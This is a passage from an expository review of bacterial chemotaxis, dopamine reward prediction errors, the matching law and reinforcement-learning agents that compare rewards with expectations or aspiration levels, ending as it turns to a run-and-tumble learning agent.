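The power law describes where cells end up, but they can take a very long time to get there. To leave a lower peak, a cell must cross a valley against its own bias, so a stronger bias concentrates cells more at a peak but also keeps them longer at a lower one. If the valley is one millimetre away and has half the concentration of the lower peak, a standard estimate of the escape time, using the measured rate of spreading, is roughly two weeks for a β of 10 and about two centuries for a β of 24.

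Clark and Grant note that in surroundings larger than a few millimetres, a cell divides before it can settle into the long-run pattern. For most cells in such places, success depends on how fast they climb the nearest slope.

Climbing fast conflicts with gathering at the peak, as the debate over the negative lobe showed. Clark and Grant explain why by picturing two cells that pass each other on a slope, one ascending and one descending. In the long run, density increases towards the peak only if the descending cell is more likely to tumble at that point than the ascending one. With only a positive lobe, the descending cell is less likely to tumble, because it has just come from higher concentrations. Adding the negative lobe makes it more likely to tumble than the ascending cell.

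Having both lobes doesn't guarantee that cells will gather at the higher concentration. In *Steady-State Chemotactic Response in E. coli*, Kafri and Azeredo da Silveira (2007) modelled cells with a response like the measured one. These cells gathered there when the average run lasted about 1.6 seconds, close to the time of the negative peak, but not when it lasted the usual one second. Their model erased the cell's memory at every tumble, an assumption they dropped in later work with Chatterjee. The power law is therefore best seen as an approximation for gentle slopes, with an exponent that depends on the timing of the response.

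### How well real cells climb

Mattingly and colleagues tracked cells swimming in gradients of MeAsp in which the concentration changed by between 10% and 40% per millimetre. The cells' drift speed up the gradient was proportional to its steepness, at 0.43 micrometres per second for each 10% per millimetre. In the steepest gradient, they drifted at only about 8% of their swimming speed.

They also calculated how much information the cells received. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cell is swimming uphill. They measured how 442 immobilised cells responded to small steps in concentration and how much the activity of 262 cells fluctuated when the concentration was constant. From these measurements and the movements of swimming cells, they calculated that CheA's activity picks up about 0.01 bits per second in shallow gradients. A cell would need about one bit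 per run to determine its direction with certainty. A source that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 56% of the time supplies about 0.01 bits per answer, so the signal during each run is only slightly more reliable than chance.

But small biases add up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest drift speed any run-and-tumble swimmer could reach at a given information rate. This limit grows with the square root of the rate, so a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of running speed. *E. coli* reached 66% of the limit set by the information its CheA picks up.

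In their model, the best possible response depends only on how fast the logarithm of the concentration is changing at that moment, so knowing the level as well would not help a cell climb faster. *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, by Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), reaches a similar result with a different method. They calculated how a swimmer with noisy senses should set its tumbling rate, and found that it needs only a running estimate of the probability that it is heading downhill. The equations for that estimate have the same form as those for receptor activity and methylation, and the calculated feedback closely fits the curve that Shimizu and colleagues measured. However, both models score a swimmer by its progress up a slope. The level would matter for judging whether the peak is worth staying at, which neither model covers.

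Cells could in principle have far more information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2026) compared the information in CheA's activity with the information in the arrival of aspartate molecules at the cell's surface. At a concentration of one micromolar, some 120,000 molecules reach the receptors each second. In very shallow gradients, CheA's activity captured only about 1% of the information they carried, although physicists had long supposed that the randomness of these arrivals limited bacteria. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, where the arrivals made the direction fairly clear and even a poor sensor could pick up much of the available information.

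Most of the loss comes from slow fluctuations in CheA's activity, which are much larger than the random arrival of molecules alone would cause. The 1% and the 66% describe different stages. Little of the available information reaches CheA, but the cell makes good use of what does.

Mattingly and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the loss. Sensing over a wide range of background concentrations makes the receptors less sensitive at high concentrations, and the teams of receptors that amplify weak signals may add noise. A better sensor might also use more energy than its benefit justifies. Precise sensing would help less in the gradients that migrating groups of bacteria create, which are steeper than any in these experiments.

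Endres (2026), in the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, finds the study compelling but argues that cells may not need the missing information. In the study's simulations, an ideal cell that used every molecule drifted only a few times faster than a real one. Endres also cites earlier theoretical work in which bacteria behave as generalists, using a strategy that secures a reasonable minimum of food whatever the shape of the gradient. The 1% figure relies mainly on information theory, and Endres would like to see it checked against detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry. Random variation in run lengths may even be useful where food is patchy, because an occasional very long run takes a cell to places it would not reach by following the gradient more precisely.

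## When bacteria do respond to the level: toxic amino acids and preferred temperatures

Each pair of receptors has only eight methylation sites, which limits how much background a cell can cancel. When few sites are free, the cell cancels the background only partly, and its swimming starts to depend on the level as well as on changes. Temperature and acidity act through the same receptors, but their levels matter even more, because cells can gather at an intermediate value instead of heading for the highest or lowest one.

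### Running out of methylation sites

Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, used FRET to measure how fully *E. coli* adapts to eight attractants. They raised the concentration, waited up to 45 minutes and compared CheA's activity with its value before the rise. A precision of 100% means the activity recovered completely. Precision fell with rising concentration for all eight attractants. It fell less for aspartate and MeAsp, which many classic experiments used, than for most of the others, so very precise adaptation seems to be the exception. Some of the largest drops in precision were for serine and cysteine, two amino acids that bind mainly to the receptor Tsr.

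To find the cause, Neumann and colleagues studied mutants without CheB, whose receptors carry nearly the maximum number of methyl groups. These receptors switched off at roughly the concentrations at which normal cells failed to adapt. But normal cells already adapted somewhat incompletely at lower concentrations, where more methylation could still have compensated. Adaptation therefore suffers before all the methylation sites are filled, probably because CheR works more slowly when few free sites are left.

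Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, use a version of the feedback equation that includes this slowdown. With m now counted per pair of receptors, it reads

dm/dt = k_R · (8 − m)/(8 − m + N) · (1 − a) − k_B · m/(m + N) · a

The first fraction shrinks as free sites become scarce, and N sets how early the shortage begins to slow methylation. With N = 2 and k_B twice k_R, methylation stops changing at an activity of 1/3 when m is 4, at 1/4 when m is 6 and at about 0.18 when m is 7. Higher concentrations require more methyl groups, so the resting activity now falls and runs lengthen as the level rises.

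Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, found that swimming cells did not adapt exactly to serine. Without attractant, the average run lasted about 1.15 seconds. In uniform serine, runs grew steadily longer as the concentration rose, and at 3 millimolar they lasted about twice as long as without attractant. In aspartate, run length stayed the same over a more than thousandfold range of concentrations. An observer could therefore estimate the serine concentration from how cells swim after they finish adapting, which would be impossible if adaptation were exact.

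### A faster climb and a looser crowd

Neumann and colleagues simulated 4,000 cells that started three millimetres from a peak of MeAsp. Lowering the precision of adaptation to about 60% hardly slowed the cells' movement toward the peak, but even a modest loss of precision spread them more widely around it. The results were similar when precision fell as concentration rose, as it does in real cells. When precision was below about 60%, the cells ran almost without tumbling and could barely follow the gradient.

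Experiments by Wong-Ng and colleagues suggest that a moderate loss of precision helps cells climb a gradient faster. The researchers let cells from one culture enter two four-millimetre channels, one in which serine rose from zero to 1 millimolar and one in which aspartate did. During the first half hour, the leading cells advanced at about 1.5 micrometres per second in serine and 0.85 in aspartate, although they swam equally fast in both. The cells might simply have been more sensitive to serine, so the team added a uniform background of serine to the aspartate channel. This gave the cells no direction to follow but disrupted their adaptation to aspartate, and their advance sped up to 1.31 micrometres per second.

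Wong-Ng and colleagues attribute most of the gain to longer runs. They calculate that longer runs help up to about three seconds, after which random collisions turn the cell too much. The result fits de Gennes's argument that the negative lobe of the response slows the climb. In serine the two lobes no longer have equal areas, so the background doesn't cancel completely.

The simulations and experiments disagree about how fast imprecise cells climb. The races did not measure where the cells end up, so there is no disagreement about that. If imprecise cells climb faster but gather less tightly, that would be another case of the conflict between climbing and gathering.

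### Does failed adaptation protect cells from serine?

Serine is a nutrient, but too much of it slows *E. coli*'s growth. *Resistance to serine in Bacillus subtilis* reports that serine blocks an enzyme the cell uses to make another amino acid, threonine. Neumann and colleagues found that serine and cysteine slowed growth above about 0.1 millimolar, roughly the concentration at which adaptation to them deteriorated. The other amino acids that attract *E. coli* did not slow growth in this way. Neumann's group suggests that evolution may have favoured imprecise adaptation because it keeps cells from gathering where serine and cysteine are toxic.

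This is a conjecture based on a match between two concentration ranges, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most of the attractants, including harmless ones, lost precision at a similar rate when compared at equal strengths of stimulation, so the loss may just be a side effect of having few methylation sites. Runs also lengthen well below the toxic range, and were already about 70% longer at 0.03 millimolar serine in the experiments by Wong-Ng and colleagues. At those concentrations too, *E. coli* would benefit from climbing faster towards serine, a nutrient it consumes early.

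Imprecise adaptation also doesn't stop cells from entering high concentrations. At the measured speed, the leading cells in the serine channel would have reached about 0.7 millimolar after half an hour. However, that experiment took place at 18°C, and serine's toxicity depends on temperature. Paulick and colleagues found that 1 millimolar serine helped cells grow at 24°C but hindered their growth at 39°C.

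To test the conjecture directly, researchers could engineer a strain that adapts exactly to serine, release it with normal cells near a source of serine, and count the descendants of each. If the conjecture is right, the engineered cells should crowd closer to the source and leave fewer descendants when the serine is toxic, but not when it is harmless. That result would show only that imprecise adaptation is useful now. Comparing related bacteria that tolerate different amounts of serine could help show whether it evolved for that reason.

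### What a set point requires

Losing the ability to follow a gradient at high concentrations limits how strongly cells gather there, but it doesn't turn them back. A set point is a level that cells approach from both sides. To see what it requires, write the cells' average drift speed as

drift = s(L) · dL/dx

where L is the level, dL/dx is the gradient and s is the cells' sensitivity, which is positive when they move towards higher levels. For an attractant that cells sense by relative change, s is χ/L. It shrinks as the level rises but never becomes negative, so the cells always drift upwards. A set point exists where s changes from positive to negative.

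*E. coli* has such a reversal for at least one chemical. According to the review *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion*, low concentrations of protocatechuic acid attract it, and high concentrations, which inhibit its growth, repel it. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* reports the opposite reversal for dopamine, from repulsion to attraction as its concentration rises. Cells on either side of that crossover would move away from it, so the population would split rather than gather there.

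A set point makes behaviour depend on the absolute level. Suppose the temperature rises evenly from 23.5°C to 41.5°C across a channel half a millimetre wide, and cells gather at 30°C, about 0.18 millimetres from the cold wall. If the whole channel warms by 3°C, they should move to about 0.1 millimetres from that wall. Cells that responded only to differences would stay where they were. The set point gives cells a fixed reference point, which reward models trained on comparisons lack unless their designers add one.

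### How a stored level produces a preferred temperature

The 30°C in that example is close to what Paulick and colleagues observed in *E. coli* exposed to serine. Without attractant, warming affects the cells much as an attractant does, lowering CheA's activity before methylation restores it. When the researchers raised the temperature in 3°C steps between 21°C and 42°C, the response was steady up to 30°C and weakened above that, but it never reversed. Cells in a temperature gradient moved towards the warm side and did not actively avoid the heat.

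Adding attractants changed the response, as did removing one of the two main receptor types, Tsr for serine and Tar for aspartate and MeAsp.

| Cells | Attractant | Response to warming |
|---|---|---|
| Both receptor types | None | Warm-seeking throughout, weaker above 30°C |
| Both receptor types | High serine and MeAsp together | Cold-seeking throughout |
| Both receptor types | Enough serine or MeAsp alone | Warm-seeking when cool, cold-seeking when warm |
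| One receptor type | The attractant it binds | Same direction throughout; high doses make it cold-seeking |

This happens because of the methyl groups that record the attractant level. In Paulick and colleagues' model, warming pushes a receptor towards its off state by an amount proportional to 1.2 − 0.2m, where m is the number of methyl groups. With 2 methyl groups the result is 0.8, and the receptor makes the cell seek warmth. With 6 it is zero, and with 8 it is −0.4, so warming acts as a repellent. The researchers chose the coefficients to put the set point near the observed range, but experiments on both receptor types support the reversal. The number of methyl groups can therefore determine which way a cell moves in a temperature gradient, even though it has no effect on swimming in a steady concentration of aspartate.

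In a cell with only one type of receptor, this reversal isn't enough to create a set point. As a warm-seeking cell heats up, its receptors gain methyl groups, so m approaches 6. The closer m gets to 6, the less the receptors respond to warming and the less methylation has to change to compensate, so the response approaches zero without changing sign.

With two receptor types, one can be nearly saturated while the other still adapts. Suppose serine has raised Tsr to 7.5 methyl groups, while Tar has 2. Tsr contributes −0.3 and Tar contributes 0.8, so the total is 0.5 and the cell seeks warmth. Warming then raises Tar to 5 methyl groups and cuts its contribution to 0.2. Tsr's methylation hardly changes because it is close to its limit, so its contribution stays at −0.3. The total is now −0.1, and the cell seeks cold. If Tsr could adapt freely, it would lose enough methyl groups to offset Tar's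 gain, and the total wouldn't change sign. The set point depends on the same saturation that makes adaptation to serine imprecise.

Paulick and colleagues watched cells gather at an intermediate temperature in 10 micromolar serine. For MeAsp alone, they measured the reversal of the response but did not show cells gathering. The reversal temperature also depends on the ratio of the two receptors, which changes as a culture grows denser. Cells from sparse cultures reversed their response at a lower temperature than usual in serine, and those from dense cultures did not reverse it at all.

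Gathering at the preferred temperature may help the cells grow. Without serine, *E. coli* grew faster as the temperature rose to about 39°C, but serine delayed growth least at around 30°C, close to where the cells gathered. However, the growth curves at 24°C and 39°C were measured in 1 millimolar serine, a hundred times the 10 micromolar in the crowding experiment, so they don't show that moving to 30°C helps cells at the lower concentration.

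Hu and Tu (2014) proposed in *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* that Tar alone could produce a preferred temperature if the resting activity changed with temperature. The later measurements count against this, since cells with only Tar never reversed their response at a fixed dose of attractant.

Hu and Tu also describe how the level can affect cells without acting through the receptors. Temperature changes swimming speed, and cells spend more time where they swim slowly. With no other influence, their density is inversely proportional to their speed, so it is 25% higher where they swim 20% slower. This effect requires no memory or comparison. Paulick and colleagues limited such effects by keeping cells in the gradient only briefly, and they measured the same reversal in CheA's activity, which doesn't depend on swimming.

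### Preferred acidity from two opposing receptors

*E. coli* avoids both strongly acidic and strongly alkaline water. Yang and Sourjik (2012), in *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point*, found that the cell seeks more alkaline water below a particular pH and more acidic water above it. The Tar receptor makes the cell seek acidic water, while the Tsr receptor makes it seek alkaline water.

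Two opposing detectors create a set point only if their relative strength changes with the level being sensed. For pH, Tsr's response has to be stronger than Tar's in acid and weaker in alkali. If Tsr's response were twice as strong as Tar's at every pH, the cell would always move towards alkali. Livne and Vaknin (2022), in *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, observed part of this change in mutants with only one of the two receptors. Cells without Tar avoided acid much more strongly around pH 5 than between pH 6 and 7. Cells without Tsr swam towards acid, even down to about pH 5.

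In Hu and Tu's model, the preferred pH varies with the logarithm of the ratio of Tar to Tsr, and Yang and Sourjik found that it changes with the density of the culture. Methylation also adjusts the relative strength of the Tar and Tsr responses, so the preferred pH depends partly on which attractants the cell has adapted to.

Other bacteria behave similarly. In *pH-Taxis of Biohybrid Microsystems*, *Serratia marcescens* formed a visible band near the middle of a gradient from pH 6.0 to 7.6. In *Systematic mapping of chemoreceptor specificities for Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Xu, Cerna-Vargas and colleagues (2023) joined the outer parts of that species' receptors to the inner part of Tar and tested the hybrids in *E. coli*. Two hybrids produced acid-seeking responses and one produced a base-seeking response. A fourth produced a repellent response when the pH moved from 7 to either 6 or 8, which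 suggests that a single type of receptor can sometimes provide a set point for pH.

Livne and Vaknin also tested how *E. coli* respond when food and a hazard come from the same place, by putting the attractant MeAsp and acid at one end of a long channel of cells. After three hours, the cells had gathered some way from the source, where the pH was above 5.2. Adding more MeAsp made them gather even farther away, probably because adapting to MeAsp weakens their attraction to acid through Tar, so it offsets less of their avoidance of acid through Tsr.

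When they replaced the acid with indole, a repellent common in the gut, and used a moderate amount of MeAsp, some cells gathered at the source and others moved away from it. A crossover in the wrong direction would produce this split, with attraction stronger than repulsion near the source and weaker farther out.

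## Dopamine neurons and rewards judged against expectation

*E. coli* records the background concentration in a few methyl groups and overwrites that record within seconds as it swims on. A learner that can recognise places could store a separate level for each of them. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, does this with a value function V, which gives each state the return that the learner expects from there on. After a step from state s to state s′ that brings a reward r, the learner computes an error:

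δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds a fraction of δ to V(s), so V rises in states where outcomes are better than expected and falls where they are worse. Between rewards, r is zero and γ is usually close to 1, so δ is nearly V(s′) − V(s), the change in expected reward from one moment to the next. V stores the level of expected reward. It accumulates from past errors, much as methylation accumulates from past departures of the receptors' activity from its resting value.

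Suppose γ is 0.9 and someone adds 1 to the reward at every step, forever. At first, every error δ is 1 higher than before. With learning, V rises by 10 in every state. The addition then contributes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 to δ, so δ signals only change once V has adjusted.

Many neuroscientists think the brain computes something like δ and broadcasts it through dopamine, a chemical released by certain neurons in the midbrain. These neurons fire about five times a second at rest. In Wolfram Schultz's recordings, which Karin and Alon summarise, an unexpected reward increased their firing. When a cue reliably announced the reward, the cue increased firing instead, and the reward no longer changed it. If the expected reward did not come, firing dropped below its resting rate. *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (Sands, Batten and colleagues, 2026)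 reports the same shift from reward to cue in dopamine measured in the lining of the nose in healthy people.

The brain also seems to store the level. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while animals chose between left and right. Neurons in part of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, came to reflect both the difference in value between the two options and the overall value of the current state.

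### Mice that jump down a virtual corridor

When an animal approaches a reward, dopamine in the striatum often rises for several seconds. Some researchers took these ramps as a sign that dopamine follows V itself, because V also rises on the way to a reward. In *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2019; published in *Cell* in 2020), Kim, Malik and colleagues tested whether dopamine follows V or changes in V. They fixed mice by the head on a running wheel and moved a virtual corridor past them at constant speed, whether or not the mice ran. The mice received a drop of water near the end of the corridor. Throughout, the researchers recorded the activity of dopamine neurons' fibres in the striatum.

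On some trials, the scene jumped forward to a point 70% of the way along, from either nearer or farther back. Dopamine rose in a brief burst that peaked at 2.25 times the top of the normal ramp after a long jump and 1.35 times after a short one, as expected of a signal of change. If dopamine followed V, both jumps should have raised it to the same height, because they ended in the same place. When the scene froze for five seconds, the signal fell to its baseline, although the mouse was no farther from the water. Kim and colleagues note that a mouse might take a frozen scene to mean that the trial was over, in which case V would fall too. Their speed test avoids this problem. Doubling the speed of the corridor made the ramp higher and halving it made the ramp lower, although the mice passed through the same places.

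The dopamine concentration behaved in the same way. The signal also did so when a bar sliding down a screen replaced the corridor, so the results don't depend on the mouse navigating through a scene.

A derivative of V isn't quite the same as a temporal-difference error. In a corridor with a certain reward of 1 at the end and a γ of 0.9, the correct values are 1 at one step from the reward, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. V rises along the way, yet moving from three steps away to two gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A mouse that had learned these values perfectly would show bursts at the jumps but no ramp. Kim and colleagues infer that a mouse's values climb steeply enough near the goal to produce a ramp. They found that jumps of equal length had larger effects closer to the water, but ordinary discounting would also cause that, so the finding doesn't show why there is a ramp.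 *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* (2022) reports that ramps grew steeper as animals learned, and that a simulated learner's errors could also ramp.

The ramp also depends on the length of the blank pause between trials. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) describes mice that ran down a virtual hallway for sucrose. Their dopamine ramped up when the pause was short, but not when it was long. The derivative account can explain this only if the length of the pause changes how steeply V rises within the hallway.

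### The same response to ten times as much juice

In the virtual corridor, dopamine follows changes in expected reward, but the jumps and speed changes don't show whether absolute or relative changes matter. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, had already recorded a result that ordinary temporal-difference learning does not predict. They showed a monkey three pictures that signalled a 50% chance of receiving 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 millilitres of juice, respectively.

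Dopamine neurons fired more at pictures that signalled more juice, but they responded almost identically to all three amounts when the juice came. The largest amount exceeded its expected value by 0.25 millilitres and the smallest by 0.025, so an ordinary δ would have been ten times as large for the largest as for the smallest. Most of the neurons fired more for larger amounts when no picture came first, so insensitivity to amount doesn't explain the similar responses.

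The neurons would produce this result if they responded to the ratio of received to expected reward. After each picture, the monkey expects half the possible amount on average, so when juice arrives, it is twice the expected amount, however much juice was possible.

### The reward-taxis model

Karin and Alon built their model on this idea. It has three equations:

d = C + μ · ln R − αg

dg/dt = ω(d/d₀ − 1)

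v = v₀ · d/d₀

Here d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, R is the expected reward (including any reward that has just arrived) and g is the activity of neighbouring neurons that inhibit them. The gain μ sets how strongly dopamine responds to a relative change, and d₀ is the resting firing rate. The animal's speed is v, and v₀ is its speed when dopamine is at its resting level. C, α and ω are constants.

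The second equation has the same effect as the feedback on methylation, so dopamine adapts exactly, and g settles at a value that grows with the logarithm of R. Recordings from mice give estimates of about 5 spikes per second for both μ and d₀. Doubling the expected reward should then raise firing from 5 to about 8.5 spikes per second, however large the expected reward was to begin with. With the model's settings for mice, inhibition cancels about two-thirds of this rise within half a second. Recordings support this part of the model. After a cue, dopamine neurons return to their resting rate, while inhibitory neurons stay more active if the cue signals a larger reward.

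| | *E. coli* | Reward-taxis model |
|---|---|---|
| What the searcher climbs | Concentration of attractant | Expected reward |
| Signal of relative change | Receptor activity | Dopamine |
| Record of the level | Methyl groups | Activity of inhibitory neurons |
| Effect on movement | Longer runs uphill | Faster movement uphill |
| Exponent β | More than 10 | About 1 |

The comparison is limited because diffusion creates the gradient that a bacterium climbs, whereas an animal has to learn which places are worth visiting before it has a gradient to follow. The model assumes the animal has already learned these values, although Karin and Alon also show how it could learn the logarithms of these values with a modified temporal-difference rule.

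### Sharing time between two sources

In the model, an animal wanders in random directions and speeds up when dopamine rises above its resting rate. Drift towards higher expected reward and random spreading then balance as they do in a population of bacteria, which gives the same power law with time in place of cell density:

time at source 1 / time at source 2 = (R₁/R₂)^β, where β = μ/d₀

Psychologists call this relation the matching law. In a typical experiment, an animal moves freely between two places where rewards appear at random times and stay until collected. Across many vertebrate species, β is near 1, often slightly below. In pigeons, the relation holds for reward ratios as high as about 500 to 1. Because μ and d₀ are both about 5 spikes per second, the model predicts a β near 1 without being fitted to behaviour. Karin and Alon call the agreement striking because nothing in the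 model requires μ and d₀ to be similar.

The difference from *E. coli* is large. If one of two sources is three times as rich as the other, an animal with a β of 1 spends a quarter of its time at the poorer source, while a searcher with a β of 10 would spend only about 1/59,000 of its time there. Matching isn't the best strategy in these experiments, because the animal would collect more by switching between the sources at regular intervals. But a low β keeps it visiting poorer sources, which is useful if they might improve.

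The model also makes predictions about altered brains. Mice that lack one of the receptors for cannabis-like compounds have a β about 30% below normal, and their dopamine responses are also weak relative to the resting rate, as the formula predicts. Losing that receptor has many other effects, so this result is only modest support for the model. The model also predicts that Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, should slow movement but leave β unchanged if the surviving neurons respond normally.

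The idea of steering by prediction errors predates this model. In 1995, Montague and colleagues simulated bees that used reward prediction errors to control their runs and tumbles. Karin and Alon credit this work with explaining observations of how real bees forage.

### Ratio or spread?

Tobler and colleagues explained their result differently, proposing that the neurons subtract the expected reward and then adjust their sensitivity according to the spread of possible rewards, such as the range or standard deviation. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, also describes the response as scaled in units of standard deviation. The experiment with the three pictures can't distinguish this account from a response to ratios, because when there is a 50% chance of an amount u and otherwise nothing, the expected reward and the standard deviation are both u/2.

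Karin and Alon propose an experiment that would distinguish their model from scaling by spread. In one block of trials, a cue is followed by a reward of either 1.5 or 0.5 units. In another block, the rewards are 11.5 or 10.5 units. The spread is the same in both blocks, so scaling by spread predicts equal responses to the larger reward. Their model predicts a much weaker response in the second block, because 11.5 is only about 5% above the average of 11, whereas 1.5 is 50% above the average of 1. At a gain of 5 spikes per second, the response would increase by about 0.2 spikes per second instead of 2.

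Data from Tobler's second monkey already provide a rough version of this test. Its pictures signalled three pairs of possible rewards: 0.05 or 0.15 millilitres, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres, and 0.05 or 0.5 millilitres. The larger amount is one standard deviation above the average in every pair, but it is 1.5, 1.54 and 1.82 times the average, respectively. If the neurons responded to ratios, their response should therefore be nearly 50% larger for the last pair than for the first. Tobler and colleagues found the same increase for all three pairs, which favours scaling by spread, although they call their evidence on this point limited. The dips after the smaller amounts are less informative, because a neuron that fires five times a second can't slow down much before it stops firing.

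Two more findings count against a strict response to ratios. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reports that dopamine responses to equal surprises are largest in the middle of the range of reward amounts, where subjective value, as inferred from choices, rises most steeply. If the responses were logarithmic, they should be largest at the smallest amounts, where a logarithm is steepest. Kim and colleagues also found that ramps and bursts were larger in blocks of trials with larger water rewards. If dopamine followed only ratios, multiplying the value of the whole corridor by a constant would not have changed the ramps or bursts.

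The model can partly explain the second finding. When Karin and Alon fitted it to mice, they added a constant, equivalent to about 3 microlitres of water, to the reward before taking the logarithm. Kim's mice normally received 5 microlitres, so the constant would still have affected the predicted responses. But with this constant, the model predicts responses that depend purely on ratios only when rewards are much larger. The logarithm fitted the responses to seven amounts of water almost perfectly, but Karin and Alon acknowledge that other flattening curves would fit about as well. The evidence that dopamine signals change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it signals relative change.

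### Does dopamine set the speed, and does it also carry the level?

The reward-taxis model requires dopamine to adjust movement from moment to moment, and recent findings on this conflict. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) had people reach for targets that were rewarded with different probabilities. Reach vigour followed the reward prediction error, even while the arm was moving. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that dopamine caused the change in vigour. Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that dopamine fluctuations lasting less than a second do not set the vigour of movements under way (described by DePape in *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller*). The mice in the sucrose hallway also reached similar speeds before the reward whether or not their dopamine ramped up.

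The matching law could still follow from the model if dopamine doesn't control speed. Karin and Alon show that β stays the same if dopamine instead lengthens the runs between changes of direction, which is closer to what *E. coli* does. To support this version of the model, experiments would have to show that dopamine affects when an animal turns.

Other recordings suggest that some dopamine neurons signal the level itself. *State and rate-of-change encoding in parallel mesoaccumbal dopamine pathways* (2024) describes two groups of dopamine neurons in one midbrain area in mice. Sustained activity in the middle of the area tracked the animal's state as it sought a reward, and brief activity towards the side tracked how fast that state changed. Kim's recordings of single neurons came from the side, which may be why they looked so much like a derivative. Wang, Toyoshima and colleagues (2021,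 *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values*) gradually raised or lowered the value of a reward promised to monkeys, and the steady firing of the monkeys' dopamine neurons tracked that value.

Dopamine activity also reflects slower signals. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) found that it reflected prediction errors, the recent rate of reward and sideways movement at the same time. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) found that dopamine in one part of the monkey striatum tracked how well the animal was performing more often than how much reward it had recently earned. Dopamine may therefore carry both the change and the level to the rest of the brain, whereas a bacterium's motors receive only the receptors' activity.

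### Agents that get used to their rewards

In temporal-difference learning, only the error is relative. The reward r for a given drop of juice is the same on the hundredth day as on the first, so V can still record what the juice is worth. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, examined what happens when the reward itself depends on expectations. They were interested in why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their simulated agents learned from

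f = w₁ · r + w₂ · (r − Q) + w₃ · (r − ρ)

where Q is the return the agent currently expects from the action it has just taken, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The weights determine how much each part counts. An agent with only the middle term habituates, because its reward shrinks as its expectations rise. An agent with only the last term compares every reward with the same standard.

The agents lived in a grid of squares with walls, a few harmful squares and one square with food, which gave a reward of 1 per visit. For each type of agent, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that led the agent to collect the most food reward over a lifetime. The average totals below count only r, regardless of how the agent experienced it.

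| Grid and task | Plain reward | Habituation | Comparison | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, food sends agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, food sends agent to a random square | Below 103 | Below 103 | 103 | 130 |

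Comparison helped mainly because it made the agents explore. All agents began with a value of 0 for every action. With an aspiration level ρ of 0.9, an empty square gives −0.9, so squares the agent has tried soon have lower values than those it hasn't. An agent with plain rewards gets 0 from an empty square and has no reason to prefer a new one, so it finds the food by chance. The comparing agent also had more information, because the designers had tuned ρ to its environment. The agent can therefore use ρ as an anchor to judge whether what it has found is good enough to stop looking.

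Agents with lower value estimates did better when the food moved. If an agent can stay at the food and its discount factor γ is 0.99, the value it learns for that square approaches 100 with plain rewards. In a small example with an aspiration level of 0.95, the value approaches 5 with comparison and about 1 with both comparison and habituation. After the food has gone, an agent that values the square at 100 takes a long time to unlearn this, while the others soon leave.

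Habituation can make an agent discount later rewards too steeply, a drawback that these worlds could hardly reveal. If w₂ is 1 and the other weights are 0, learning settles where Q = ½r + ½γQ′, with Q′ the value of the best next action. This is equivalent to halving an ordinary agent's rewards and lowering its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.495. Such an agent would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 10 five steps later, because it would value the later reward at only about 0.3 times the immediate one. An agent with plain rewards would value the later reward at about 9.5 times the immediate one and wait. Each grid had only one source of food at a time, so the agents never faced this choice.

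A fixed aspiration level can mislead an agent that is still learning, even though it doesn't change which behaviour is best over a lifetime of fixed length. In a version of the larger grid where the food always returned the agent to its starting square, repeated visits kept lowering the value of that square. The comparing agent then began to avoid the food because eating sent it back there. From the square next to the food, the agent took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects a bad outcome gets a positive signal when the outcome is neutral. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life worked equally well, raising the average total from 132 to 145.

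If the aspiration level is too low, the agent settles for too little. At −0.1, for example, every empty square gives a reward of 0.1, and the agent will probably never find the food. Comparison also does not help when the options have similar average rewards. Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten options whose rewards varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The best option averaged 1 and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. The comparing agents did no better than those with plain rewards and remained dissatisfied. Subtracting the same ρ from every option leaves the small gaps between them just as hard to detect.

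## Agents rewarded for progress

Dubey and colleagues changed how their agents judged a reward, but the food was always worth 1. In *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025) studied a learner whose feedback contains only the kind of comparison a bacterium makes, never an absolute level.

### A learner in the bacterium's position

The simulated agent moves one position per step around a ring of 1,000 and can either continue or reverse. If the concentration one step ago was at least as high as two steps ago, the penalty is 0 for continuing and 1 for reversing. If it was lower, the penalties are swapped. The penalty therefore depends only on the direction of the latest change, not on the background concentration or the steepness of the slope.

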